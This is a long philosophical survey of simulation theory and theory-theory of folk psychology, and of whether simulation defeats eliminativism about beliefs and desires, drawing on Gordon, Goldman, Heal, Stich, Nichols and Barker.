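# Simulation Theory and the Claim That Folk Psychology Cannot Be Refuted

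## The claim that folk psychology is a false theory, and the simulation alternative

Folk psychology is the everyday practice of describing, explaining and predicting people by their beliefs, desires and other mental states. Since the 1980s, philosophers and psychologists have disagreed about what makes this practice possible. Many hold that people have an internal theory of the mind and apply it to one another. Simulation theorists hold that people mainly use their own minds as a model of someone else's. The dispute bears on eliminativism, the more radical position that folk psychology is a seriously false theory and that beliefs and desires do not exist. If the practice relies on no theory, it is unclear what eliminativists are calling false.

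### Mindreading and propositional attitudes

Suppose Steve wants a banana and believes there are none left at home but the local grocery still has some. Anyone who knows this can explain why he has just left the house and predict where he is going. They can also fit their own plans to his, by meeting him at the shop or preparing a surprise party while he is out. This example, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997), illustrates mindreading, the capacity to represent and reason about other people's mental states.

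Steve's belief and his desire are propositional attitudes, mental states whose content can go into a that-clause, as in "Steve believes that the grocery has bananas." He could have a different attitude with the same content (he might only hope that the grocery has bananas) or the same attitude with a different content. A mindreader has to get both the attitude and the content right, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* counts attributing attitudes and attributing contents as separate minimum requirements.

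Mindreading covers a cluster of abilities. *What is folk psychology?* (Stich and Ravenscroft 1994) gives a partial list of five. People describe one another in mental terms, and they use these descriptions to explain what others have done. They predict what others will do. They also anticipate behaviour without putting anything into words, as when spectators at a baseball game look towards the hot-tempered manager the moment the umpire sends off his star player. Finally, they assent to general statements about the mind, such as the statement that someone who believes all scorpions are poisonous, and learns that Henry's pet is a scorpion, will typically come to believe that Henry's pet is poisonous. Prediction is the most impressive of these abilities, because it can often be checked independently. Nearly everyone expects a motorist approaching a red light to stop, and she usually does. Any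 account of mindreading has to explain this success, even one that treats beliefs as a fiction.

### The four claims of the eliminativist

Eliminativists compare beliefs and desires with phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning objects released, and with the witches whom inquisitors blamed for local disasters. Historians ask whether Lincoln signed the Emancipation Proclamation because he wanted to abolish slavery or because he thought it would weaken the Confederacy. If the eliminativists are right, both answers are wrong, since Lincoln had no wants or thoughts. The philosopher Jerry Fodor, a defender of beliefs and desires, wrote that this result might well be "the greatest intellectual catastrophe in the history of our species".

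Eliminativists have not always kept the parts of their position separate. Stich and Ravenscroft find four claims in it:

1. "Belief", "desire" and similar words are theoretical terms of a commonsense theory of the mind. (Eliminativists use "folk psychology" as the name of this theory, and not only of the practice.)
2. The theory is seriously mistaken. Much of what it implies about the causes of behaviour is false.
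3. A mature science of the mind and brain will make no use of beliefs and desires.
4. Beliefs and desires do not exist.

The second claim presupposes the first. A skill or a custom can be clumsy, unreliable or out of date, but it can't be false, because it doesn't consist of claims. So unless a theory underlies the everyday use of "belief" and "desire", there is nothing for claim 2 to be about. Yet most of the literature that Stich and Ravenscroft surveyed passed over claim 1 and dealt with claim 2, debating how good or bad the supposed theory is.

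It is less clear how the other two claims are supposed to follow. Some writers seem to infer directly from the theory's being false that beliefs do not exist. Claim 3 then follows almost immediately, because a mature science would not refer to things that do not exist. Others seem to argue that because the theory is false, it will not be part of future science, and that beliefs therefore do not exist. Stich and Ravenscroft found few explicit arguments for this last step. It needs one, because people have held badly false theories about real things, such as the stars.

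Critics had attacked claim 1 before simulation theory appeared. Some argued that the principles of commonsense psychology are partly normative, concerning how people ought to think as well as how they do, or that the principles are true simply because of what their words mean. Others pointed out that people use talk of the mind to warn, promise and congratulate as well as to predict. Eliminativists conceded most of this but replied that folk psychology is still a theory about the causes of behaviour, whatever else people do with it. The simulation theorists' objection is harder to answer this way because it concerns prediction and explanation, the uses that the eliminativists' reply relies on.

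### Why anyone thinks there is a theory

Claim 1 seems odd because ordinary people do not take themselves to be applying a theory when they say that Anna thinks someone is at the door, and especially not when they report their own thoughts. Someone who sincerely says "I believe that it is raining" seems to be in a position to know. If such reports cannot be wrong, then beliefs exist and eliminativism is false.

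The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars answered this line of thought in 1956 with a story he called "anthropological science fiction". Stich and Ravenscroft treat it as one of the two historical roots of claim 1. Sellars imagined ancestors whose language had words only for public objects and their public properties. A genius among them, Jones, notices that his fellows behave intelligently even when they are not thinking out loud. To explain this, he supposes that inner episodes, a kind of silent speech, cause what they say and do. He teaches his companions the theory, and they apply it first to one another and later to themselves. At first they need to watch their own behaviour to describe their thoughts, but they learn to do without this after Jones applauds their correct self-descriptions and frowns on the incorrect ones. By the end of the story they say "I am thinking that it will rain"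 just as people now do, and speak of the special access each has to his own thoughts.

Their words would still be theoretical terms, like "molecule" in the theory of gases. If Jones had been a crank, every one of their reports could be false. Stich and Ravenscroft draw this consequence, which Sellars did not stress. Jones is fictional, but the story shows that people could talk about their own minds as they now do and be wrong, so the ease and sincerity of such talk cannot by itself refute the eliminativist.

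In the story, Jones stated his theory and taught it, but real parents teach their children nothing of the kind, and a neighbour who is asked for the principles of her theory of mind will not know what the question means. Cognitive science, the other root of claim 1, answers this difficulty with the notion of a tacit theory, which is stored information that guides a person's capacity even though the person cannot state it.

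Grammar is the standard example. Competent speakers can tell at once whether a sentence of their language is well formed. Linguists who follow Noam Chomsky explain this by a grammar that speakers have internalised, though most speakers would need training in linguistics to understand a statement of it. Fodor illustrated the same idea in 1968 with a little man who lives in the head and keeps a library. When his owner means to tie a shoe, the little man takes down the volume on shoe-tying, reads the first instruction and presses the button that sets the left hand moving. The owner never needs to know what the book says. A serious theory then replaces the little man with a staff of more limited little men, then still more limited ones, until the only operations left are ones the nervous system carries out directly.

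Stich and Nichols (1992), in *Folk Psychology*, report that by the early 1990s the dominant way of explaining cognitive abilities was to posit an internal body of rules or principles. Researchers had done this for language, object recognition, solving mathematical problems and predicting how everyday objects move. The approach extended naturally to mindreading, resulting in theory-theory, the view that mindreading draws on an internally stored body of information about how minds work. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Adam Morton introduced the name in 1980 to emphasize that "folk psychology is a theory" is itself a theory, and not an obviously true one.

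A sample of what the stored information might contain is the law of the practical syllogism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives in roughly this form:

*If a person desires an outcome G, and believes that doing A will bring G about, then, other things being equal, she will decide to do A.*

Suppose you want a copy of *The New York Times* and believe that you can buy one at a shop called News & Booze. A predictor who knows both facts applies the law to them and derives that you will decide to go to News & Booze, just as one might derive how a stone will fall from a physical law and the particular circumstances. The predictor need not want a newspaper, or imagine wanting one. The law holds only "other things being equal" (you may be ill, or may want something else more), so a theory-theorist needs to explain how people recognise the exceptions. Theory-theorists disagree about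 where the laws come from. Some think that children arrive at them much as scientists do, by forming and revising hypotheses, while others think that the laws are largely innate.

Such a law matters to the eliminativist because it could be false. It relates desires and beliefs to decisions, so if people actually make decisions in some quite different way, everyone who relies on the law is mistaken. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory of Mind* therefore presents theory-theory as the major premise of the standard argument for eliminativism.

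### Calculating and modelling

Stich and Nichols, critics of simulation theory, gave what became the usual introduction to it. An aeronautical engineer wants to know how a newly built aeroplane will behave at a certain speed. She can calculate the answer from the specifications and a textbook of aerodynamics, or she can build a model, put it in a wind tunnel and watch. The second method also takes what Stich and Nichols call "a bit of theory", since she must have some idea which properties to copy, such as the shape of the wing but not the colour of the paint. But the prediction comes from the model rather than the theory. Stich and Nichols credit the comparison to a 1987 paper by Arthur Ripstein.

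They then apply it to people. To find out whether a rising politician would obey an order to give painful electric shocks to someone in the next room, one could apply the best available theory of obedience to the facts of his life and personality. One could also run the experiment on people who resemble him psychologically and see what they do.

A person can try either method in her head. She can memorise the textbook and do the sums mentally. If she imagines the wind tunnel instead, the imagined aeroplane meets no real air, so whatever it does must come from information about aeroplanes that she already has. When she predicts a person, however, she has a real specimen to work with, her own mind. She can give it the beliefs and desires of the target (the person whose states or behaviour she wants to predict), let it reach a decision, and use that decision as a prediction instead of acting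 on it. In the newspaper case she imagines wanting the paper and believing that News & Booze sells it, finds herself deciding to go there, and expects you to do the same. Her deciding may conform to the law of the practical syllogism, but it does not follow that the law is stored in her mind, just as a model aeroplane can conform to the laws of aerodynamics without containing a textbook of them.

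The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out two ways in which the comparison is inexact. An engineer can state the aerodynamics she uses, while the psychological theory that theory-theorists have in mind is mostly tacit. Simulators also do not build a model, because they themselves serve as the model.

Simulation theory is the view that mindreading works chiefly in this second way. Part of its appeal is economy. In *Rethinking the Simulation Theory* (2025), Robert Gordon, one of its founders, still asks why a system would build a general theory of systems like itself when it could simply use itself as a stand-in for them. That is a good reason to take the idea seriously, although brains may well work uneconomically. Stich and Nichols judged in 1992 that the available evidence made simulation theory very implausible.

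### Where simulation theory came from

The idea behind simulation theory is much older than the theory. Simulation theorists have found it in what David Hume and Adam Smith wrote about sympathy in the eighteenth century, and in the tradition of *Verstehen* (German for "understanding"). The best-known representative of that tradition, Wilhelm Dilthey, wrote about how we understand human beings and their history. Theodor Lipps's 1903 account of empathy is another precursor. Davies (1994) recounts in *The Mental Simulation Debate* that in the middle of the twentieth century the idea was part of a dispute about whether the methods that explain the physical world also suit history and the social sciences. W. V. Quine suggested in 1960 that we attribute beliefs by a kind of dramatic re-enactment, in which we project ourselves into the speaker's state of mind and then say what comes naturally to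 us in that state.

The present debate dates from 1986, when Gordon published "Folk Psychology as Simulation" and Jane Heal published "Replication and Functionalism". Heal contrasted two ways of understanding others, a "functional strategy" and a "replicative strategy", and argued that the replicative strategy is a much more plausible account of what people do. Alvin Goldman followed in 1989 with "Interpretation Psychologized". Unlike the older writers, the new simulation theorists often appealed to experiments, beginning with Gordon's use of findings on how children come to understand false beliefs.

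Goldman and Heal disagree about how much simulation theory depends on experiments. Goldman treats it as a hypothesis in cognitive science, while Heal has argued that we can know *a priori*, without experiments, that simulation plays a substantial part in understanding other people. On Goldman's reading, a defence of belief and desire based on simulation theory rests on a psychological hypothesis that further experiments could overturn.

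Stich and Nichols wrote early on that if Gordon and Goldman are right, they have "pulled the rug out from under the eliminativists", because folk psychology would not be a theory and so could not be a false one. How far this reply succeeds depends on whether simulation leaves any theory that could be false. Davies observes that theory-theory combines several claims, about how adults predict one another, how children learn to do so, what mental states are, and what it takes to have the concept of one. Someone could accept that adults predict one another by simulation and still hold that grasping the concept of belief consists in knowing a theory.

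Simulation may also not work on minds unlike our own. A wind tunnel gives the right answer because the model resembles the aeroplane in the relevant respects. People resemble one another a good deal, though not completely. It is much less clear whether they sufficiently resemble a language model, which is a neural network trained to predict text and usually trained further to act as an assistant. How far anyone should trust the impression that such a system believes what it says depends on that resemblance.

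## How mental simulation works, step by step

Suppose Maya wants sushi for dinner and believes she can order some by calling Yama Sushi. Her flatmate Ben knows this and wonders what she will do. On the simulation account, he imagines wanting and believing what Maya does and sees what he decides. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the sushi case (without the flatmates) to explain Jane Heal's view, and it works equally well for comparing her view with those of Alvin Goldman and Robert Gordon. The three disagree about what happens between the imagining and the prediction, which affects how much of a simulation could be false.

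### One prediction in four steps

Ben first has to choose his inputs. He has just eaten and dislikes raw fish, so he has to imagine wanting sushi while keeping his own tastes out of the simulation, which simulation theorists call quarantining them. The imagined states also have to affect his reasoning as the real ones would. Gregory Currie and Ian Ravenscroft, philosophers who defend a form of simulation theory, argue that they do. Someone who imagines believing that Rome is in France, and who really believes that people in France speak French, can conclude within the imagined scenario that people in Rome speak French. Because real beliefs can combine with imagined ones in this way, Ben doesn't have to imagine believing that restaurants answer their phones or that dinner costs money. He can use the beliefs he already has.

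Not everyone accepts that this step involves special pretend states. In *Without pretense*, Tooming questions whether explaining the relevant experiments requires pretend beliefs, and whether pretend desires are distinct from ordinary ones. If pretend desires are not distinct, simulation theorists need another explanation of why Ben, who now in some sense wants sushi, doesn't order any.

Next, Ben feeds these inputs into his own decision-making system. When Maya's system works on her actual desire and belief, it is on-line, and its decision will normally make her pick up the phone. Ben's system is off-line, so it produces something like a decision but doesn't make him act on it. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry adds that the process often stops short of a decision and only establishes which options would be attractive. For example, a chess player who imagines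 being in her opponent's position may find two moves tempting and a third plainly bad. She can't tell which of the two he will play, but she doesn't expect the third.

Ben then has to recognise that he has arrived at a decision (and not, say, a craving) and that it is a decision to call Yama Sushi. Finally, he attributes the decision to Maya. The pretence is now over, and Ben really believes that Maya will decide to call. He can act on this belief, perhaps by asking her to order him some rice.

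Barker, in *Computer Modeling and the Fate of Folk Psychology* (2002), describes the same sequence in a standard test for children. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, someone moves it to a box, and the child must predict where Sally will look for it. A child who simulates Sally forms a pretend desire to find the marble and a pretend belief that it is in the basket, then decides to look in the basket. The child comes out of the pretence with an ordinary belief that Sally will look there. Barker proposes an innate control mechanism that disconnects the child's reasoning from its usual inputs and outputs, then ascribes the result to Sally once normal operation resumes. So a brain that simulates needs extra machinery, even if it stores no theory. Stich and Nichols argued for this reason that nobody could tell which account was simpler without working computer models, and Barker built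 his models in response.

### Goldman's three stages

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, which Gordon co-wrote, Goldman (2006) divides the procedure into three stages. First, Ben runs the simulation and arrives at a simulated decision. Then he introspects this state and classifies it as a decision. Finally, he projects it onto Maya by judging that she will decide to call Yama Sushi.

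Goldman means something quite specific by introspection. A process in Ben's brain takes the neural properties of the simulated state as its input and gives the type of state as its output, somewhat as a thermometer turns heat into a reading. Ben doesn't infer what state he is in from his behaviour, or from a theory. (Goldman has a separate account of how Ben identifies the content of the decision.)

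Goldman includes the second and third stages because he thinks that simulating someone is not yet mindreading. To represent Maya as deciding something, Ben has to judge that she is deciding it, which requires the concept of a decision. A pretend decision is not a judgement about Maya or anyone else. On this view, the simulation helps cause the mindreading, but the mindreading consists in the final judgement.

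### Gordon's simulation without introspection

Gordon rejects the second and third stages. In Goldman's account, Ben imagines himself in Maya's situation, observes what he decides, and transfers the result to her. In Gordon's account, Ben imagines being Maya in her situation, much as an actor takes on a part. When he asks within the simulation, "What will I do about dinner?", "I" refers to Maya. Gordon calls this shift a recentring of one's egocentric map. After the shift, Ben has nothing to transfer, because he is already representing Maya as being in a certain state of mind, even if he never judges that she is in it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the "radical" version of simulation theory. In the "moderate" version, the predictor ascribes the pretend states to himself before projecting them onto the other person.

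Sometimes Ben does want to put into words what Maya believes. For this Gordon proposes what he calls the ascent routine, based on a suggestion by the philosopher Gareth Evans. If someone asks whether you believe that Manchester is bigger than Sheffield, you think about the two cities rather than look inward for a belief, and if you conclude that Manchester is bigger, you answer yes. Ben can do the same while simulating Maya. To find out whether she believes that Yama Sushi delivers, he asks himself, in her role, whether it delivers. Critics object that the routine fits beliefs better than desires or decisions. *Simulation Theory With or Without Introspection* defends Gordon with Wittgenstein's idea that a person who says "I want sushi" is expressing a desire, not reporting something she has observed in herself.

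Gordon later considered three options for where the inputs come from, in *Simulation, Predictive Coding, and the Shared World* (2021). The predictor could suspend all his beliefs and desires and start from nothing, keep all of them unchanged, or keep them and modify them as needed. Gordon dismisses the first option because it throws away good information. If there is a puddle in someone's path, for example, she will probably step round it for the same reason Ben would. The second option leaves no room for differences between people. He compares the third with video compression, where each frame starts as a copy of the one before and the system stores only the changes.

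Suppose Ben saw this morning that Yama Sushi had gone out of business. On Gordon's 2025 account, if Maya knows this too, Ben has nothing to adjust, and he uses the fact when he plans in her role just as he would in his own planning. If she hasn't heard and thinks the restaurant is still open, he has to disconnect the fact from the planning he does in her role, which Gordon calls decoupling, and replace it with an "as if" fact, that the restaurant is open. Attributing knowledge therefore takes no extra steps, attributing ignorance takes one (decoupling), and attributing a false belief takes two. Gordon thinks this explains why some non-human primates and young children can attribute knowledge but not belief, while none can attribute belief but not knowledge. The account fits this pattern well, but a theory-theorist could also accommodate it by supposing that the principles about belief are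 more complicated than those about knowledge.

People can also run the procedure backwards to explain what someone has done. Ben hears Maya on the phone and wonders why she is calling. He tries out different inputs until his own planning system produces a decision to call. Gordon takes this idea of "inverse planning" from the cognitive scientists Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum. They proposed that people invert a theory of planning, whereas Gordon proposes that people invert the planning process itself. Gordon notes that they acknowledged a simulation account would fit their data just as well, so we can't use data of this kind to determine whether Ben is using a theory.

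### Heal on thinking about the same things

Heal (2009), in *Co-Cognition and Off-Line Simulation*, first published in 1998, separates two ideas that she thinks people have confused by calling both simulation. One is a hypothesis about machinery in the brain, that people take their decision-making off-line. Only experiments can show whether it is true. The other concerns what whole persons do when they understand each other, which is to think about the same subject matter. Heal calls this co-cognition, and her *a priori* claim is about it, not about the machinery. To work out what Maya will do, Ben thinks about sushi, restaurants and telephones, as she does, and hardly needs to think about her mind at all.

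Heal also limits co-cognition to rational transitions between states that have content, such as the step from Maya's desire and belief to her decision. If Maya has taken a drug and Ben wants to know how it will affect her mind, he needs information about the drug, because thinking about what she is thinking about won't help. He could take some himself, but that would not count as mental simulation. Heal therefore leaves part of mindreading to theory, but not reasoning about beliefs and desires, the part that concerns eliminativists most.

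Heal explains that Ben can learn about Maya by thinking about restaurants because people are at least minimally rational, in the sense that connections in their thoughts tend to follow connections between things in the world. Nichols and Stich (1998), in *Rethinking Co-cognition*, reply that it doesn't matter whether the thoughts are true. Two members of the same religious sect can predict each other's conclusions very well even if their whole doctrine is false, because they share it. Nichols and Stich offer this as a friendly amendment, and it seems right. If Ben and Maya both wrongly believe that Yama Sushi is cheap, his prediction will be just as good.

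Nichols and Stich mainly criticize Heal's claim that thinking about others' thoughts "requires" co-cognition in "usual and central cases". They find it unclear what "requires" means, which cases are central, and how much someone has to know about a subject to co-cognize. They imagine Jack, an atheist who can make no sense of Pam's New Age religion. To him, a sentence about karma being "prigilated" is gibberish. But if someone tells him enough of what Pam believes, including what she thinks follows from being prigilated, he can predict that she also believes a friend of hers will lose something called his Clear, even though he can't think that thought himself. Heal replied that Jack still co-cognizes in a very thin sense, because he grasps the logical form of Pam's thoughts. Nichols and Stich conclude that Heal's claim is false on its stronger readings, and that on the weakest it is true but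 nobody has ever denied it.

The example shows that Jack doesn't need to understand Pam's subject matter. It is weaker evidence against the idea that he uses his own reasoning instead of a theory of how she reasons, since he may well reach the answer by drawing the conclusion from her premises himself.

### What makes a mental process a simulation

Heal doesn't require Ben's brain to use the same machinery as Maya's. Heal imagines a mind with two separate decision-making mechanisms that follow the same logical principles, one for real beliefs and desires and the other for imagined ones. If Ben used the second mechanism to predict Maya's decision, Heal would still count his imagined decision as a simulation of hers. Others disagree, and the dispute has produced several definitions of simulation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out.

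On the simplest definition of mental simulation, one mental state simulates another if it resembles it in some significant respect, such as its content or causal role. Suppose Lisa is looking at a yellow banana and Tom visualises one. His image resembles her experience, so it simulates it. But her experience also resembles his image, so the definition implies that her seeing the banana simulates his imagining one, which is absurd. Goldman repaired the definition by adding that the simulating state must fulfil one of its own functions by resembling the other state. Plausibly, visual images have the function of resembling visual experiences, and not the other way round.

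Susan Hurley, another simulation theorist, objected that this account still counts some cases that aren't simulation. A woman might know so much about vision that she could construct an image of a banana by reasoning from that knowledge alone. Her image would resemble Lisa's experience and serve the function of an image, but she would have produced it the way theory-theorists describe. Hurley therefore defines simulation as the reuse of a mechanism. Lisa uses her visual system for its primary function, seeing, while Tom reuses his for something else. The woman reuses no visual mechanism, so she isn't simulating.

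Goldman replied with a counterexample of his own. While Lisa looks at her banana, someone else uses his visual system to visualise the Golden Gate Bridge. He is reusing the right mechanism, but nobody would call his image of a bridge a simulation of seeing a banana. The encyclopedia's working definition therefore combines the two ideas:

*Mental state M\* is a simulation of mental state M if and only if M\* resembles M in some significant respects, the process that generates M uses a certain type of cognitive mechanism, and the process that generates M\* reuses a mechanism of that type.*

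This definition has odd consequences too. If Napoleon visualised a red apple in 1815, his image was a simulation of every experience of seeing a red apple that anyone has had since. Defenders can accept this, because they are defining a technical term, not reporting what people ordinarily mean. But as the example shows, the definition doesn't mention understanding other people. Minds might be full of simulated states that play no part in mindreading, so simulation theorists have to show both that simulated states exist and that mindreaders use them.

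The evidence that imagination reuses existing mental mechanisms is strongest for vision. Visualising activates some of the same brain areas as seeing, and patients who have lost awareness of the left side of what they see also leave out the left side of what they imagine. For imagined beliefs, direct evidence of reuse is scarce. Simulation theorists argue that evolution would probably have reused an existing mechanism, since new ones take resources to build and maintain. Currie and Ravenscroft add that imagined decisions draw on the person's real beliefs, which would be hard to explain if separate mechanisms handled the two. These arguments are reasonable but much weaker than the findings about vision. This weakness matters because the dispute with eliminativists is about beliefs.

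Stich and Nichols (1997), in *Cognitive Penetrability, Rationality and Restricted Simulation*, drew a more drastic conclusion from the variety of things people call simulation. They argued that these things don't form a theoretically interesting category. In their view, some of the processes clearly exist, but off-line simulation driven by pretence, the kind Ben carries out, remains controversial. Heal agreed with them that using a single label for them all does more harm than good.

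Many simulation theorists also count mirroring as simulation, although it involves no deliberate imagining. In the early 1990s, neuroscientists in Parma found cells in the brains of macaque monkeys that fire both when the monkey grasps something and when it sees someone else do so. In a 2003 brain-imaging study of disgust in humans, the left anterior insula responded both when people inhaled foul smells and when they watched disgusted faces. Critics reply that such findings show only a correlation, and that for actions, mirroring may follow understanding instead of producing it. The evidence is stronger for emotions. People with Huntington's disease, who have difficulty feeling disgust, also have difficulty recognising it in faces, although they can still recognise it from other visual cues. Mirroring contributes little to the question about beliefs, however, because nobody can tell from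 a wrinkled nose which restaurant Maya will call.

### What in the procedure could be false

The table lists the steps in Ben's prediction and classifies each as a procedure, the application of a concept, or a piece of information.

| Step | What it involves | Could it be false? |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the inputs | Information about restaurants and about Maya; for Goldman, also the concepts of belief and desire | Yes |
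| Deciding off-line | A procedure | No, though it can lead to a false prediction |
| Reading the result | For Goldman, a classification that applies the concept of a decision; for Gordon, at most a question about the world, asked in Maya's role | Goldman's classification can; Gordon's answer can be wrong about how things look to Maya |
| Attributing it to Maya | For Goldman, a judgement that applies the concept of a decision; for Gordon, often no separate step | The judgement can |

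The encyclopedia article *Simulation Theory* points out that when Ben decides off-line, he doesn't rely on a belief in any causal principle of folk psychology. His mind moves from a desire and a belief to a decision, and this process, like digestion, is neither true nor false. It will mislead him if Maya's mind works differently from his, but Barker notes that Ben needn't assume that their minds work alike, as long as they do. Barker adds that Ben's mind operates as if it contained principles about how people behave, and that this "operative theory" could not be radically wrong, because it reflects how human minds in fact operate. This argument holds only to the extent that other people's minds work like Ben's.

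People also accept generalisations about one another, and these can be false. If Ben knows that Maya is happy whenever she gets sushi, and sees the delivery arrive, he can infer that she is happy without simulating anything. But Gordon suspects that many such generalisations are products of simulation, not inputs to it. He is confident that people tend to avoid stepping in puddles, although he has never studied their behaviour, and he thinks he is projecting his own wish to stay dry. If someone asks him whether a runner in a hundred-metre race would go round a puddle or straight through it, he doesn't consult a rule. He weighs the desire to stay dry against the desire to win as if both were his own, and his answer depends on whether it is a real race or a practice run. If he is right, people could still predict behaviour in the same way after the generalisation was refuted. However, Gordon's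 impression of his own thinking is weak evidence about how other people think.

It is harder to show that the concepts used in simulation are safe from refutation. If Ben is wrong about Maya because she wants pizza tonight, that doesn't threaten folk psychology, since she still wants something. A concept by itself is neither true nor false, but if there are no desires, every claim that someone has one is false. On Goldman's account, Ben makes claims about mental states when he chooses his inputs, classifies his simulated decision and attributes it to Maya. On Gordon's account, he makes fewer of these claims. He can start with facts about restaurants and consider them from Maya's position, and he may never apply the concept of belief unless he goes on to use the ascent routine.

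Either version of Ben can still correctly predict what Maya will do. "Maya will call Yama Sushi" mentions no mental state, and it is true if she calls. But an eliminativist would say that "Maya has decided to call Yama Sushi because she wants sushi" is false even if she calls.

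## The argument that a method cannot be refuted, and its gaps

Suppose that Ben does predict Maya's phone call by putting himself in her place. An eliminativist who says that he is relying on a false theory has to explain which theory she means. Several philosophers have concluded that she can't. Their argument, the immunity argument for short, has four steps:

1. The case for eliminativism depends on folk psychology being a seriously false theory.
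2. Only something that makes claims can be false.
3. People predict and explain one another by simulation, which is a method and makes no claims.
4. Therefore folk psychology is not a false theory, and the case for eliminativism fails.

The argument goes back to Gordon's *Folk psychology as simulation* (1986) and Goldman's *Interpretation psychologized* (1989). Gordon later described simulation as exercising a skill rather than applying a theory.

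Stich and Nichols, who criticized simulation theory, conceded in 1992 that it would defeat eliminativism if it were true. They compared the argument to jujitsu because it uses the eliminativists' own move against them. Eliminativists reject beliefs as the posits of a false theory, and Gordon and Goldman reject the tacit theory as the posit of another false theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy goes further and describes the whole debate as baseless without the assumption of a tacit theory. That would also undermine the many opponents of eliminativism who defend folk psychology as a fundamentally sound theory.

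Even if every step of the argument is right, beliefs might still not exist, because the argument only removes a reason for denying them. It also has weaknesses that remain even if people really do simulate one another.

### Recipes, rules and networks

A bread recipe that leaves out the yeast produces flat loaves. The recipe is bad, but its instructions aren't false, because an instruction to mix flour and water doesn't describe anything. Its title, "Light Country Loaf", can be false because it describes what the baker will get.

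Stich and Ravenscroft make a similar distinction using Fodor's little man, who looks things up in a library inside the head. For some tasks he may need one book of statements, such as the laws of some branch of physics, and another of instructions for using those laws to solve problems. Only the statements can be false. The instructions can work well or badly, but it makes no sense to ask whether they are true, even if people call them a theory.

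Someone who predicts other people's behavior by simulating them would have good reason to give up the method if the predictions kept failing, but the failures wouldn't show that nobody has beliefs.

Eliminativists could face the same difficulty even if simulation theory is wrong. Stich and Ravenscroft point out that the mindreading system might contain only instructions. For example, it might have a rule for predicting what someone will do from what she wants and thinks, but no general statement about how people behave. If "folk psychology" refers to that system, it cannot be a seriously mistaken theory. If the system contains both statements and instructions, the term could refer to the whole system or only to the statements, and only the statements could be false.

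The system might also store its information without using sentences. A connectionist network, for example, stores what it has learned in the strengths of the connections between many simple units. Stich and Ravenscroft note that some networks translate easily into a set of statements, but others may have no unique, well-motivated translation. Two researchers could then derive different lists of statements from the same network, one containing a falsehood that the other lacks, and nothing about the network would make either list the correct one. (The same problem could arise for language models, which are also networks.) Stich and Nichols use "theory" so broadly that such a network would still count as a theory. Theory-theory could therefore be correct without giving eliminativists a false theory to point to.

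This possibility is awkward for eliminativists who hope that research on networks will discredit folk psychology. Barker reports that the eliminativist Paul Churchland has suggested that people may understand one another by matching each case to a learned prototype rather than applying stored generalisations, and that artificial neural networks could model this. If he is right and the networks have no favoured translation, he cannot call the mechanism behind everyday mindreading false.

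Barker's own work suggests that a false theory is harder to distinguish from an unreliable method in practice. His program, ProtoThinker, answers questions about what people believe. In one test, a user tells it that Brown is intelligent and believes that Smith is a banker and that every banker is rich. The program infers that Brown also believes that Smith is not poor. One version does this by running its own reasoning off-line. Another, which Barker built to represent theory-theory, passes the question to a separate module. Barker found that the module couldn't use stored principles about belief without replicating Brown's reasoning, so he gave it a copy of the program's reasoning machinery and left the principles out. He still describes the module as having a theory that could be radically mistaken, because a programmer could alter the module without changing how the program itself reasons.

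By Stich and Ravenscroft's standard, the altered module would be unreliable, not false. But if it always went from "Brown believes that Smith is rich" to "Brown believes that Smith is poor", anyone could write down the false generalisation that matches its behaviour. An eliminativist could attack generalisations of this kind, whatever the mindreading system contains. She would then have to show that people's predictions are regularly wrong, but most everyday predictions turn out right.

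### Folk psychology outside the head

In 1994 Stich withdrew the concession he and Nichols had made, because Ravenscroft had persuaded him that it was a mistake. Other philosophers had reached much the same view at about the same time. One of them, O'Brien (1993), in *A Conflation of Folk Psychologies*, accused Stich of conflating the theory of mind implicit in folk psychology with the mechanism that enables people to make judgements about minds.

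Stich and Ravenscroft distinguish two readings of "folk psychology". On the internal reading, it refers to the mechanism in the head that does the mindreading. On the external reading, it refers to the generalisations about the mind that people accept, or to a theory that organises them. The philosopher David Lewis called these generalisations platitudes. Nearly everyone agrees with them and knows that nearly everyone else does. Most people would agree, for instance, that someone who watches a traffic light turn green usually comes to believe that it has changed, and that someone in a bar who wants a beer will typically order one unless they have a stronger desire that conflicts with doing so.

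The two readings can differ even if theory-theory is true. People would accept endless variations on these platitudes, so the brain can hardly store each one separately. The platitudes are also incomplete, because a full account of mindreading would probably need principles that nobody could state.

Simulation theorists can accept all this. They deny that Ben has to consult the platitudes to make his prediction, but he would still agree with the platitudes if asked, and a theory built from them could be false. The immunity argument starts from the claim that people simulate, which is about the mechanism in the head, but the eliminativist needs only some theory of beliefs and desires that is false. Stich and Ravenscroft therefore replace what they call the "jazzy claim" that simulation undermines eliminativism with the more modest claim that eliminativists have to adopt the external reading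 if simulation theory is correct.

A simulation theorist might also try to defend the platitudes. Barker thinks that children begin by simulating and gradually develop explicit principles through practice. These principles should then be roughly right, for the same reason as his "operative theory". This is plausible for principles about behaviour, but for principles about beliefs it assumes that human minds work by means of beliefs, which the eliminativist denies. The processes in Ben's and Maya's minds could match perfectly even if both of them misdescribe those processes.

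The external reading guarantees the eliminativist a target, but Stich and Ravenscroft doubt that it is a very good one, partly because too many theories fit the platitudes. They compare this with a problem in linguistics. Some theorists, including Stich in 1972, have held that a grammar only needs to give a simple account of speakers' judgements about which sentences are well formed. Several quite different grammars might do this equally well, and all would then be equally correct.

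The platitude about ordering a beer shows how the same thing could happen in psychology. One theorist might derive it from a principle about the strengths of desires, and another from a principle about how people rank possible outcomes. If neuroscientists found nothing in the brain that varies as the strength of a desire should, they would refute the first theory but not the second, and nobody could say which of the two had been the folk theory.

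But the eliminativist has a good answer. All these theories entail the platitudes, so if the platitudes are false, so are the theories. The choice between theories matters only to someone attacking the extra concepts that theorists introduce, whereas beliefs and desires already appear in the platitudes.

The platitudes are hard to refute because they are vague. They hold only "usually" or "typically", and Stich and Ravenscroft see no obvious way to decide which of them count as folk psychology or how widely people must accept them. Watching customers in bars won't refute the platitude about beer, because people who say they want a beer generally order one. To refute it, the eliminativist would have to show that these people don't really want anything.

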